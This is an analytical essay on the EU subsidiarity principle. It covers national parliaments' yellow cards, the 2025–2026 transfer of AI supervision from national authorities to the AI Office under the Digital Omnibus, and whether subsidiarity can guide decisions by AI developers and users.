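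The second card concerned the European Public Prosecutor's Office, a body to investigate and prosecute fraud against the EU budget. The European Commission proposed it in July 2013, and fourteen chambers objected. The Commission's reply, *On the review of the proposal for a Council Regulation* (2013), counted their objections as 18 of 56 votes, two for each of the 28 member states at the time. This was one vote short of the usual threshold of a third, so the card depended on the lower threshold for criminal justice.

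Several parliaments thought national prosecutors could deal with the fraud, helped by existing EU bodies such as Europol and Eurojust, which coordinate investigations. The Czech Senate said the Commission had not shown why the new office should handle cases confined to one country. The French Senate liked the idea of an EU prosecutor but wanted a college representing all the member states instead of a central office that could give orders.

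The Commission answered with figures from OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office. Of the criminal actions that OLAF had sent to national authorities between 2006 and 2011, 54.3% still had no court decision. National authorities had dismissed about half of the rest before trial. Excluding countries at 0% and 100%, conviction rates ranged from 19.2% to 91.7%. These figures are much stronger evidence than a bare claim that the EU would do better, although a low conviction rate could also mean that OLAF had sent weak cases.

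Sweden and Slovenia suggested that the EU should focus on the countries where prosecution was weak. The Commission replied that the situation in particular countries was not decisive if national action was generally insufficient. The Court took the same position in Estonia's case two years later. The Commission treated the French idea of a college as a matter of proportionality, because the choice was between two kinds of EU office. It maintained the proposal unchanged three weeks after confirming the yellow card.

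*The EPPO Draft Regulation Passes the First Subsidiarity Test* (*German Law Journal*, 2015) criticises this reply as hasty. One of its points is that the treaty allows the Council to create the office but does not oblige it to, although the Commission had claimed in its impact assessment that the EU had an obligation to act.

The treaty again required unanimity in the Council, but it also let at least nine countries go ahead without the others, and twenty did so in 2017. The law they adopted gave the office a college with one prosecutor from each participating country, so the French Senate's idea had more success in the negotiations than in the subsidiarity review.

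The third card, in 2016, concerned posted workers, whose employers send them to work temporarily in another member state. The Commission wanted the host country's mandatory pay rules to apply to them in full, and its labour law to apply after 24 months. Fourteen chambers from eleven countries objected. They had 22 votes, above the threshold of 19, according to the Commission's reply, *On the proposal for a Directive amending the Posting of Workers Directive* (2016).

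All eleven countries except Denmark were in central and eastern Europe, where lower wages helped companies compete for work in the west. Eight chambers argued that wages should converge through economic development, not legislation. Nine complained that the Commission had justified the proposal too briefly. Denmark's parliament wanted the text to recognise national control over pay more clearly. Six chambers in France, Italy, Spain, Portugal and the United Kingdom sent comments that mostly found the proposal compatible with subsidiarity. The geographical pattern suggests the parliaments disagreed at least as much about economic interests as about the right level of government.

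The Commission said it wanted a more level playing field for companies and equal protection for workers in the same place. Member states could already extend the host country's rules to more sectors, but the Commission wanted to oblige all of them to do so, and such an obligation "cannot be established at national level". This argument is almost circular, like the one for the chatbot regulation whose aim was to have one rule. The Commission found no breach of subsidiarity and kept the proposal. The directive that became law in June 2018 was stricter than the version the parliaments had opposed, since it shortened the 24 months to 12, with a possible extension to 18.

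In all three cases, the result depended more on the Council's voting rules than on the number of objections. Monti II needed unanimity, and the Commission withdrew it. The prosecutor's office also needed unanimity, but the rules let a smaller group of countries go ahead without it, and one did. The posted workers directive drew the most objections of the three, but it needed only a qualified majority, and it passed. The Commission did not concede a breach of subsidiarity in any of them. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the view in *The EPPO Draft Regulation Passes the First Subsidiarity Test* that the Commission uses reasoned opinions to find out whether a proposal is politically feasible, not whether it respects subsidiarity.

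### How often parliaments object

On 27 November 2025 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on how the procedure was working. The resolution, *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025), counts 577 reasoned opinions since 2009, along with 3,803 other contributions from national parliaments. The reasoned opinions led to three yellow cards and no orange card. Parliament also found "little evidence" that they lead the Commission to alter its proposals significantly. The resolution passed by 337 votes to 245, with 12 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025).

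Parliaments sent 14 reasoned opinions in 2024, down from a peak of 84 in 2013, according to the European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025). Sweden's parliament sent six of the 14, and 31 of the 39 parliamentary chambers sent none. The most contested proposal, on calculating companies' taxable income, drew three opinions worth six votes.

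The Commission attributes part of the drop in 2024 to the change of Commission that year, when there were fewer new proposals. But 2025 was similar. IPEX, the platform on which EU parliaments share their documents, recorded 18 reasoned opinions that year. Four proposals drew two opinions each, and ten drew one. Hungary and Slovakia both objected to the plan to phase out Russian gas imports. Their opinions counted as four votes, the highest total of the year but 14 short of a yellow card.

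### Why the review so often fails

The most common complaint is about the eight-week deadline. That may be enough time for one parliament to reach a view, but a yellow card requires many of them to do it at the same time, and a parliament that decides in the seventh week has little time left to persuade others. But Sweden's parliament regularly meets the deadline, and it sent 32 of the 185 reasoned opinions that Jaroszyński found for the period from November 2014 to October 2019, so time is probably not the whole problem. Domestic politics can also prevent a response. *The EPPO Draft Regulation Passes the First Subsidiarity Test* notes that Estonia's parliament may have stayed silent on the prosecutor's office because of elections.

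The threshold is far higher than the number of objections a proposal usually draws. In those five years parliaments objected to 78 proposals, and 44 of these drew a single opinion. Parliaments issued 185 opinions in total, about 1.2% of the 15,444 there would have been if every chamber had objected to every proposal. Jaroszyński puts the share at 0.5% because he divides the number of challenged proposals, rather than the number of opinions, by that total. Some parliaments must have stayed silent because they agreed with the proposals. But a high threshold also discourages objections, because a parliament that expects to object alone has less reason to spend time on an opinion.

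When parliaments reach the threshold, the Commission reviews its own proposal. It has already decided that the EU should act, consulted on the idea and published a justification, so finding a breach would mean admitting a mistake. It also applies a lenient standard. In the posted workers case, it said that its review involved the same assessment as the Court's, which is only whether the EU's lawmakers were entitled to conclude that the EU could do better. Judges have reasons for such restraint, but the Commission wrote the proposal and could easily look at the question again. If the Court and the Commission both use the lenient standard, nobody is required to decide whether the EU or its member states would do better.

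Parliaments also weaken their case by raising objections other than subsidiarity. Jaroszyński found that 34% of the 185 opinions raised proportionality, 20% national sovereignty or the constitution, and 16% conferral, while 43% complained that the Commission had not justified its proposal properly. Most opinions used several kinds of argument. The Commission can set many of these points aside. For the prosecutor's office, it declined to examine in detail the objections that the office's powers went too far or might violate fundamental rights, and promised to address them elsewhere. The EU's General Court confirmed in November 2024 that the protocol gives national parliaments a role only in subsidiarity, not in proportionality, though an appeal was pending when the Commission reported this.

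This explanation is incomplete, because 82% of the opinions did contain an argument about subsidiarity in the treaty's sense. Some consisted of little more than a claim that member states could do better. Others showed that the parliament's own country was managing well, which does not answer the Commission's question about member states in general. Jaroszyński considers this unavoidable and thinks it naive to expect a national parliament to compare the EU with all the member states, since it knows its own country's laws best.

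The last weakness is that the review comes only at the beginning. The European Parliament and the Council often change a proposal a great deal. They send the positions they adopt to the national parliaments, but the protocol does not give the parliaments another eight weeks to object. Both the shorter limit for posted workers and a 2020 rule that made lorries on international routes return to their company's home country every eight weeks came from negotiations between the lawmakers. In October 2024 the Court annulled the lorry rule because the lawmakers could not show that they had enough information to assess its proportionality. Although the ground was proportionality rather than subsidiarity, the case shows that an important and poorly supported rule can enter a law after the national parliaments' only formal chance to object.

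It is hard to say how much each of these causes matters. The European Parliament also mentions a lack of transparency and limited knowledge of how the EU makes laws, and it wants to survey national parliaments to find out why they use the procedure so little. The threshold seems to explain why there have been so few yellow cards. The Commission's role as judge of its own proposals is the more likely reason that none of the three cards led to a finding of a breach, since those cards had already met the threshold.

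### The case for the procedure

Supporters of the procedure think counting yellow cards misses most of what parliaments do. Since 2006 the Commission has also had a "political dialogue" with them, in which they can comment on anything, including policy, without claiming a breach of subsidiarity. IPEX recorded 377 such contributions in 2025, about twenty for every reasoned opinion. The Commission's departments reply to these contributions and pass comments on legislative proposals to the officials who negotiate with the European Parliament and the Council. The Commission says some parliaments increasingly want to take part earlier, when proposals are easier to change.

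Jaroszyński makes a similar case for reasoned opinions. The duty to take account of them applies even when only one parliament objects, and the treaties protect that duty, whereas the Commission could end the political dialogue at any time. A single well-argued opinion may improve a law by pointing out a wrong legal basis or a conflict with a national constitution. In his view, parliaments should be valued individually, not only when enough of them object together.

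This is reasonable, but there is little evidence that such opinions have much influence. Jaroszyński studied what the parliaments wrote, not what happened to the proposals afterwards, and he acknowledges that measuring the opinions' impact needs further research. The dialogue has also not simply replaced the reasoned opinions, since the Commission's count of opinions of all kinds fell from 663 in 2012 to 402 in 2023 and 252 in 2024. In the replies described in its 2024 report, the Commission defended the proposals that parliaments had challenged.

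A stronger argument is that national parliaments can also defend their powers through their governments, which sit in the Council. A parliament that can control its government may not need a reasoned opinion. According to IPEX, Denmark's parliament sent no reasoned opinions or political dialogue contributions in 2025, but its European affairs committee must accept Danish ministers' negotiating position before they agree to important EU laws. Some other parliaments can make a minister withhold agreement until they have finished examining a proposal. The final design of the prosecutor's office shows that governments can win changes in the Council that their parliaments could not win through the subsidiarity review.

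The Council is a less reliable safeguard when a proposal needs only a qualified majority, as the posted workers case showed. Governments and parliaments may also want different things. Paul De Hert, a law professor, has argued that governments sometimes used the EU to approve sensitive criminal justice measures that their own parliaments then had to accept. The early warning mechanism is most useful in such cases, because it lets a parliament object to a proposal that its government supports.

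### Proposed repairs

In October 2024 COSAC, the conference of national parliaments' committees on EU affairs, recommended extending the review deadline from eight weeks to ten and lowering the yellow card threshold from a third of the votes to a quarter. The European Parliament wants twelve weeks.

More time would help parliaments coordinate, but lowering the threshold to a quarter of the votes might change less than supporters hope. Between 2014 and 2019, three proposals drew 13 votes each, when a quarter of the available votes was 14. The lower threshold would have produced no extra yellow cards in those years, unless it had encouraged another chamber to join. A quarter of the current 54 votes, rounded up, is still 14, and the highest totals were six in 2024 and four in 2025.

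Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change* reports that the Commission opposes lowering the threshold and says doing so would require a treaty change. The legal point is correct, since the protocol has the same status as the treaties and all the member states would have to ratify an amendment. Changing the eight-week deadline would also require a treaty change. The Commission can still be more flexible under the current treaties. It already excludes the period from 20 December to 10 January from the deadline, and it has promised a joint reply to all the objecting parliaments once their opinions represent seven votes.

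The European Parliament also supports a "green card", which would let a group of national parliaments suggest EU action. This would give them a more constructive role than objecting. But it would not make the subsidiarity review stricter, and it could lead to more EU legislation.

Two other ideas in the resolution deal more directly with the weaknesses of the review. One is for the Commission to reassess subsidiarity after the negotiations if the amendments require it. This would not require a change to the protocol, but it could delay a law or upset a compromise. The other is a discussion about a "subsidiarity court", which would take the final judgement away from the institution that made the proposal. The Parliament links this to a future treaty revision, so it is unlikely to happen soon.

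Jaroszyński doubts that new procedures would solve the problem, because the current rules already let parliaments take part and some of them do not seem interested in EU affairs. That is probably true of some chambers that send nothing, but the argument is less convincing for the fourteen that objected to the posted workers proposal. They met the deadline and passed the threshold, and the Commission still did not change its mind.

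## How the EU divided AI supervision between national authorities and the AI Office

In August 2026 the AI Office took over the supervision of many AI systems from national authorities. National parliaments barely contested the change. Several governments opposed it in the Council, some expressly on subsidiarity grounds, and the final law contains exceptions that match part of what they asked for. Because the parliaments' formal review and the governments' bargaining dealt with the same text, their results can be compared.

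### The division of 2024

The AI Act of 2024 assigned supervision of general-purpose AI models to the AI Office and supervision of most AI systems, such as a hospital's chatbot or an employer's hiring tool, to national market surveillance authorities. This fits subsidiarity fairly well. One model can be used in thousands of products across all 27 EU countries, and testing it takes rare expertise, while a national authority is closer to the hospital or employer that uses a particular system. The Act already gave the AI Office some powers, though not exclusive ones, over systems whose developer had also built the underlying model.

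The Commission's 2021 impact assessment justified the Act as a whole by arguing that AI can be part of any product that circulates in the single market, so member states could not achieve the Act's aims alone, and that differing national rules would obstruct trade. Recital 176, in the preamble of the final Act, briefly restates the aims and concludes that they meet both conditions of the subsidiarity test. Article 1, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets out these aims, which combine a better internal market with a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. As in the tobacco cases, linking a market aim to a protective one makes the subsidiarity test easy to pass. The argument supports common rules for AI products, but it has little bearing on who should check that companies follow them.

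National parliaments raised no formal objection to the AI Act proposal. The European Commission's *Annual Report 2021* (2022) sorts that year's 16 reasoned opinions by subject, and none concerned the Act. Some parliaments commented in other ways. The Council received the Portuguese Parliament's *Opinion on the application of the Principles of Subsidiarity and Proportionality* (2021) in July 2021 and the Italian Parliament's opinion of the same title (2022) in April 2022, a year after the proposal.

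National parliaments could not have reviewed the AI Office's role, the most centralised part of the Act, for subsidiarity, because the 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those rules during the negotiations, long after the eight-week period for reasoned opinions had ended, and the Commission created the AI Office only in January 2024.

### A justification in two sentences

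On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which it presented as a simplification of the Act. The proposal would postpone the rules for high-risk systems, which are mainly systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and safety components of regulated products. It would also make the AI Office solely responsible for supervising many systems built by the developer of their general-purpose model, and for supervising AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

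The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) deals with subsidiarity in two sentences. It argues that because the AI Act was adopted at EU level, "amendments to that Regulation need to be made at EU level". This is true of every amendment to an EU law, even one that returned all supervision to the member states, because no national parliament can rewrite EU law. The Commission needed to explain why national authorities could not supervise these systems well enough, but the two sentences do not mention those authorities.

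The Commission also did not carry out an impact assessment. It described the changes as "technical in nature" and saw no policy options that it could meaningfully test and compare. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) notes that the Commission's own guidelines require an assessment when it expects major impacts or spending, or when it has a choice between alternatives. Within about three months, governments had suggested three alternatives, which would have confined the AI Office to cross-border cases, to developers' duties, or to cases on which a national authority had not acted. The Commission could have compared any of these with a full transfer.

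In 2021 the Commission committed to publishing a "subsidiarity assessment grid", a standard form for checking subsidiarity and proportionality, with important proposals that have an impact assessment. Because this proposal had no impact assessment, the commitment did not apply to it.

The proposal's budget is hard to reconcile with its description as "technical". The Commission estimated that it would need 53 full-time posts for its new supervision work and for an EU-level scheme in which companies can test AI under supervision. It could fill 15 by moving existing staff but would have to find the other 38. It added that member states would save money because they would no longer supervise the systems concerned. This transfers work from one level of government to another, and subsidiarity concerns which level should do it. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from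 the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, argues that making far-reaching changes through a fast procedure meant for technical amendments itself contradicts subsidiarity and proportionality.

The word was reasonable for some of the proposal, such as a single application form for the bodies that test high-risk products. The Commission also received 513 responses to a call for evidence in autumn 2025, though Niestadt considers the consultations quite brief.

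### The case for central supervision

The Commission had better arguments than the one it used. When a chatbot gives harmful advice, the fault may lie in the model, its instructions or its filters. If one company made all three, an authority that already supervises the model is well placed to examine the rest. Twenty-seven authorities investigating the same chatbot would repeat one another's work and might reach different conclusions. The preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final version of the Omnibus, gives similar reasons, citing coherence, clarity and effectiveness, and the reach and impact of the systems concerned. These reasons concern scale and effects, so they address the added-value condition directly.

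The evidence that national authorities could not do the job is much weaker, and consists mostly of delays. Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. The Commission's proposal reported delays in naming them and the bodies that test high-risk systems. The preamble to the final regulation, adopted in July 2026, still refers to the delayed establishment of national authorities. In February 2026, Ireland asked the other governments to consider a German suggestion to extend the deadline or allow a pause before the Commission challenged countries that had missed it.

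But an authority that is late may still prove competent. The same regulation gave national authorities time to prepare by postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most sensitive uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The transfer to the AI Office, however, has no end date. The EU level was not fully ready either. Technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and lawmakers told the Commission to give the AI Office adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Capable national authorities are still needed after the transfer, because they supervise most deployers and the many systems that companies build on someone else's model.

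### What the governments said

In February 2026 Cyprus, which was chairing the Council of the EU, gave governments eight days to comment on its second compromise text. The Council's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects replies from 21 governments. The compromise text already left national authorities to supervise regulated products, such as medical devices, and critical infrastructure.

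Estonia came closest to applying the treaty's test. It called the clause's compatibility with subsidiarity and proportionality "legally questionable" because it was unclear why national authorities would be insufficient. The AI Office's exclusive power would also apply regardless of a system's risk or cross-border impact. Estonia proposed limiting that power to cases with cross-border aspects. This follows the treaty's words "in so far as", but it might have left national authorities few systems to supervise, because large developers sell the same products nearly everywhere.

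Poland accepted that central supervision had technical and organisational advantages, but asked the Commission to uphold subsidiarity. It warned that if a few companies continued to dominate general-purpose models, there could be "a de facto transfer of most supervisory functions" to the European level. It also worried that the Commission would gain access to sensitive personal data held by public bodies. Poland feared, too, that a company might put its model and its system into separate subsidiaries to escape the AI Office, a concern that favoured more centralisation.

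The Netherlands expected the AI Office's remit to grow for the opposite reason, that small organisations would find it easier to build their own general-purpose models. Both forecasts could prove right at different times, and either would mean that a rule that looks limited today covers more systems later. The Dutch government doubted that the AI Office would have enough expertise in every field. It was also concerned that if the Office decided not to pursue a case, a national authority that suspected a breach could not step in.

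Germany supported part of the transfer. It wanted the AI Office to supervise AI in very large platforms. It also wanted the Office to supervise systems from developers whose models pose systemic risk (the most capable general-purpose models), unless those systems were part of regulated products. It recognised that this could reduce national authorities' workload. It opposed going further, particularly where the AI Office would displace established supervisors such as those in finance. It mainly objected that the choice of supervisor would depend on who had developed the model rather than on the system's risk.

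Austria was concerned about the AI Office's independence, because the AI Act treats the Office as the Commission itself, which is a political institution. An authority that supervises AI used by the police or the courts can see their data and internal processes, so Austria argued that it must be a national body that nobody can use to interfere with them. Austria thought police forces might well develop general-purpose models for their own use, which would bring them directly under the AI Office. It also wanted national authorities to enforce the Act's bans, because it thought a system designed to assess product risk could not adequately protect fundamental rights.

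Sweden said such changes would normally require a careful impact assessment. It also wanted national authorities to be able to refuse the AI Office's requests for help when helping would seriously disrupt their own work. France reserved its position, and Spain had no objections to the main clause.

### Ireland and the Digital Services Act

Ireland compared the plan with the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. Under that law, the country where a platform has its main establishment normally supervises it. The Commission alone enforces the special duties on systemic risk that apply to the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission and the national authority can both enforce the remaining duties against these platforms, but the national authority may act only if the Commission has not opened proceedings over the same infringement.

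Ireland, where many large platforms have their European headquarters, proposed sharing the supervision of AI in such platforms too, but its draft reversed the priority, so that the AI Office could have acted only where the national authority had not. Ireland also urged caution about further centralisation until the EU had had time to assess whether the division of supervision under the Digital Services Act had worked.

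Unlike exclusive power, shared enforcement lets one authority act if another is slow or unwilling, which would have closed the gap that the Netherlands identified. But the two authorities may disagree about who should lead, and a company may not know whom to satisfy. The lawmakers preferred a single supervisor for AI in the largest platforms, reasoning that the Commission could then apply both laws coherently. However, the preamble allows authorities to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, which removes part of the benefit of having one institution enforce both.

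### The final rule

The AI Office's new powers started on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Under the amended Article 75, it alone enforces the AI Act against developers of systems that run on their own general-purpose models. This also applies when the model and the system come from different companies in the same "undertaking", a term Article 75 leaves undefined although Czechia and Italy had asked lawmakers to clarify it. The AI Office also has exclusive power over AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

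National authorities still supervise several kinds of AI system even when the same developer made both the system and its model. These include systems related to products under EU safety laws, systems for critical infrastructure such as electricity and water, and systems for the administration of justice. National authorities also supervise systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", which concerns financial supervision. This condition presumably applies only to financial institutions, since otherwise the exception for police and border authorities would have almost no effect. None of these exceptions applies to AI in very large platforms.

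National authorities normally supervise deployers. The AI Office supervises a deployer only if that deployer is also the developer or belongs to the same undertaking as the developer.

For the systems in its remit, the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority. It can order access to a system, inspect business premises, impose fines and charge daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. If national law requires a judge to authorise an inspection, the judge may check that it is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the investigation is necessary. The AI Office must notify the authority responsible for the national market concerned before restricting or withdrawing a system, but does not need that authority's consent.

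### Two hiring tools

Suppose OpenAI sells a tool that ranks job applicants using its own model, and a supermarket chain in Porto uses the tool after the high-risk rules for hiring take effect in December 2027. The AI Office supervises OpenAI for both the model and the tool. A Portuguese authority supervises the supermarket, which has its own duties as a deployer, such as assigning competent staff to oversee the tool. If rejected applicants complain that the tool marks women down, the Portuguese authority can investigate how the supermarket uses it. To have the tool itself examined, the authority must send the AI Office a reasoned request, and it may wait up to four months to learn whether the Office will act.

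Suppose a software firm in Lisbon sells a tool that does the same job using the same OpenAI model. The Portuguese authority supervises both the firm and the supermarket, and it can order the firm to correct the tool. The AI Office supervises only the model. If the fault is in the model, the Portuguese authority cannot make OpenAI retrain it. If OpenAI bought the Lisbon firm, supervision of the tool would pass to the AI Office, even though the software and the danger to applicants would be the same.

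This supports Germany's objection, but the rule has some merit. When one company controls both the model and the tool, a single authority can trace a fault through both and order a correction wherever it is needed. When two companies share the work, each already answers for its own part, so splitting the supervision creates fewer problems. The developer's identity therefore affects how easily an authority can investigate, but it is a poor guide to how much local knowledge the investigation needs, since that is the same for both tools.

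### Which objections became exceptions

The table compares the governments' main requests with the final Article 75 and the new articles that follow it.

| Government | Request in February 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Limit the AI Office to cross-border cases | Not adopted |
| Estonia | Set out the AI Office's powers in the law itself, not in later Commission acts | Largely adopted |
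| Poland | Involve national authorities when the AI Office needs access to public bodies' AI systems | Adopted |
| Germany | Exempt areas with established financial supervisors | Adopted for certain systems provided by financial institutions |
| Austria | Exempt policing, migration, borders and courts | Adopted for systems provided by police and border authorities, and for the administration of justice |
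| Austria | Leave the Act's bans to national authorities | Not adopted |
| Netherlands | Leave all deployers to national authorities | Not adopted for deployers in the developer's own undertaking |
| Netherlands | Close the gap that arises when the AI Office does not act | Partly adopted, through requests that the AI Office must answer within four months |
| Ireland | Let national authorities act first on AI in very large platforms | Not adopted |
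| Sweden | Allow national authorities to refuse requests for help | Not adopted |

The exception for police, border authorities and financial institutions is a smaller success than it looks, because it depends on who provides the system. Outside the large platforms, the AI Office supervises a system only when the same undertaking developed both the system and the model. The exception therefore matters only if a police force or a bank has its own general-purpose model, which few do today. If a police force buys a finished system from a large model developer, the AI Office supervises that developer, unless another exception applies, and the national authority supervises the police as the deployer. The AI Office also supervises a credit-scoring tool that a model developer sells to banks, although Germany had wanted financial supervisors to keep such systems.

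The exception for courts is wider because it depends on what the system is for. But it covers only part of the AI Act's category of justice and democratic processes, since it leaves out systems meant to influence elections.

The order of events suggests that the governments' comments influenced the law, but does not prove it. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March, about two weeks after the deadline for comments, and then had to agree on a text with the European Parliament, which may have wanted some of the same changes.

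### What national parliaments said in 2026

At least eight parliamentary chambers sent opinions on the proposal, but none appears to have been a reasoned opinion. The Council circulated seven of them under its standard heading, *Opinion on the application of the Principles of Subsidiarity and Proportionality*. They came from the Czech Senate (2026), the Italian Senate (2026), the Dutch Senate (2026), the Portuguese Parliament (2026), the Czech Chamber of Deputies (2026), the Romanian Senate (2026) and the Polish Senate (2026). An opinion under this heading need not contain any argument about subsidiarity.

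The Czech Senate thought developers could abuse a plan to let them skip registration when they judged their own systems not to be high-risk. It also criticised weakening the duty to train staff in AI, the change the Commission expected to produce most of the savings. The EU affairs committee of the Polish Senate asked lawmakers not to sacrifice fundamental rights to competitiveness. Neither opinion mentioned the AI Office, although Poland's government had called the transfer its second priority in the negotiations.

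Timing may help explain this. The Polish committee received its government's draft position on 26 March, a month after the deadline for comments in the Council and nearly two weeks after the Council had settled its position. The committee adopted its opinion on 21 April. A chamber that waits for its government's view before forming its own can easily miss the part of the negotiations when its view would matter most.

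Germany's regional governments had their own reasons not to object. The Bundesrat (2026), which represents them, welcomed the aim of harmonising the EU's digital rules in its opinion of 27 March, though heise online's *Digital Omnibus* reports that it also criticised the details. Berlin's state government, the Senate, said that no state had raised subsidiarity concerns in the Bundesrat's committees. The Bundesrat had already asked for more centralisation in an earlier resolution. It called for the AI Act to be enforced in principle at EU or federal level, according to the resolution's title as given in a reply from the federal government (Bundesregierung, 2026).

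This is a problem for any review that relies on lower levels of government to defend their own powers. Supervising AI takes money and scarce experts, and a regional government may be glad to pass the work upwards. It may have sensibly judged that it lacks the capacity, which is useful evidence on sufficiency, or it may want to save money on a task it could do well. The subsidiarity review does not show which motive applied, because a chamber that agrees with a transfer does not have to explain why.

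The European Commission (2026) replied to the Bundesrat on 17 June, three weeks before the lawmakers adopted the regulation.

### Bargaining as a substitute for review

In this case, bargaining in the Council did more to shape the outcome than the parliaments' review. Governments asked why national authorities were insufficient, proposed narrower versions of the transfer and identified practical problems that the Commission had not discussed. The final text addresses some of these points by giving national authorities several roles, although a number of the exceptions are narrow. This suggests that a parliament worried about subsidiarity may do better to influence its minister early than to send an opinion to Brussels.

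This bargaining did not amount to applying the subsidiarity test. Governments most firmly protected the areas closest to state power, such as courts and policing, and paid less attention to whether a national authority would be better placed to supervise an ordinary hiring tool. Estonia's question never received a proper answer. None of the final regulation's 47 recitals mentions subsidiarity, and the recital on the AI Office's new role explains the benefits of central supervision but gives no evidence that national supervision would fall short. This would probably still meet the Court's lenient standard.

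The bargaining was also less open. The Council marked the governments' comments for limited distribution, whereas reasoned opinions are public. A citizen who wanted to know why Portugal's authority could no longer investigate the developer of a particular chatbot would learn more from those comments than from the Commission's justification.

The lawmakers applied a stricter standard elsewhere in the same regulation. They removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for developers' monitoring plans, because the EU should harmonise such conditions "only where strictly necessary". If they had applied the same test to supervision, they might well have kept the transfer for chatbots that one company sells in identical form across Europe. The transfer would have been harder to justify for a hiring tool whose supervision requires close knowledge of national employment law, whoever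 built the model behind it.

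## Applying the test to companies and users as well as governments

The dispute over the AI Office was about which public authority should supervise a company. But developers, deployers and users make most decisions about an AI system before any authority looks at it. Those decisions fall outside Article 5(3), but people also apply the older idea of subsidiarity outside government. *Do We Need Subsidiarity in Software?* (2025) gives the example of a boss who follows the principle by not micromanaging her employees. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV devoted an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to AI. Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) reports that he wants stricter state and international regulation of AI companies and wants individuals and communities to help shape the technology. This would move some decisions up from companies to governments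 and others down to the people affected. Whether subsidiarity can guide these changes depends on how well a test written for governments fits companies.

### Where the comparison between states and companies fails

Portugal's government can ask the EU for deference because Portuguese voters chose it and can remove it, but nobody elected OpenAI. OpenAI also earns money from the products its own rules govern, so a strict rule may reduce its sales, while other people may bear the harm from a lax one. A developer can also change a model's behaviour overnight, whereas a parliament usually needs months and a public vote to change a law.

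In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Tony Rost, who directs an institute on the governance of superintelligence, rates six ways of governing AI against six criteria. The leading developers' voluntary safety commitments did worst, failing on four. Rost observes that the developers define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results themselves. They can also revise a commitment without consulting anyone, and when one company weakens its standards, its rivals have a commercial reason to follow. These are one person's ratings, and Rost accepts that the voluntary design may explain the result as well as the models' capability does. In the EU, the AI Office's new powers add some outside control.

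Users can sometimes leave a service they dislike. The economist Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that people can discipline local governments in a similar way, by moving to places whose taxes and services they prefer. In *Assessing subsidiarity*, Ederveen, Gelauff and Pelkmans (2006) doubt that this works well between European countries, because few workers move. They expect more from "voice", meaning citizens' ability to monitor and control their governments. Changing chatbots is much easier than changing countries, but a patient in Porto cannot choose the model behind the hospital's chatbot, and a nurse has to use whatever the hospital bought. Someone harmed by another person's misuse of a model may never have been a customer.

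Competition for users can also make things worse. Ederveen and colleagues discuss the economist Hans-Werner Sinn's argument that governments intervene where markets fail, so competition between governments may bring the same failures back. The argument also applies to companies. If users prefer a chatbot that refuses less, developers will gain users by reducing refusals, even those that protect other people.

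Companies and governments also do not form a single hierarchy. A town lies within a region and a region within a country, so it is clear which level is higher. A change to an OpenAI model can affect people in more countries than any Portuguese law can, yet in Portugal OpenAI is a regulated business that has to obey Portuguese law. If a higher level is one whose decisions cover the lower level's people and others besides, OpenAI is at a higher level than a hospital that uses its model. A developer that fixes one behaviour for the whole world is therefore centralising a decision, and should have to justify this to the hospitals and users whose choice it removes.

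### What survives of the legal test

The two conditions of the EU test still make sense for companies and users. One can ask whether a hospital keeps its chatbot's mistakes rare enough and whether the developer would do better, just as one can ask such questions about Portugal and the EU. The words "in so far as" also apply, because a developer can take over part of a decision and leave the rest to the deployer.

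The principle of conferral does not apply to developers, because no treaty lists their powers. A developer may do whatever the law and its contracts allow. Unlike national parliaments reviewing a draft EU law, hospitals do not have eight weeks to object to a new model, or votes that could force its developer to reconsider. Davies's complaint that the higher level chooses the aim is more serious here, because a developer can choose its aim in private and has a financial interest in the choice.

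The presumption in favour of the lower level is the hardest part to transfer. Ederveen and colleagues reject it even for governments. They regard subsidiarity as neutral between levels and would use cost-benefit analysis to decide where each decision belongs. Follesdal puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to centralise, which helpfully settles what to do when the evidence is poor, as it often is with AI. But this presumption needs a reason to favour the smaller unit, and that reason varies with the party. It is strongest for users deciding about their own lives. A hospital's claim is weaker and comes mainly from its duties to its patients. A supermarket that ranks job applicants with AI can hardly claim deference on behalf of the people it rejects. A developer cannot claim to be a self-governing community, though it can still tell a government that a rule is unworkable or disproportionate.

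### Five questions

The five questions in the table are this reference's adaptation of subsidiarity, not a statement of EU law. They build on the treaty and on a test by the economist Jacques Pelkmans. Applying his test, as Ederveen and colleagues describe it, means asking whether economies of scale or cross-border effects give countries a reason to act together, whether they could cooperate credibly without central power, and how much implementation and enforcement has to be central.

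| Question | Closest part of EU law | What changes with companies and users |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the effects? | "Scale or effects" | It counts everyone affected, including people who never use the system |
| Can the lower level see and prevent the harm? | Sufficiency | It includes what the lower level could do with better information or help from others |
| Would a higher level do better? | Added value | The higher level may be a company with its own interests |
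| What is the least it must take over? | "In so far as", and proportionality | A company has to limit its own rules too |
| Who can contest and reverse the decision? | None in the test itself, though courts and parliaments provide some review | Users and deployers may have no route of appeal unless someone creates one |

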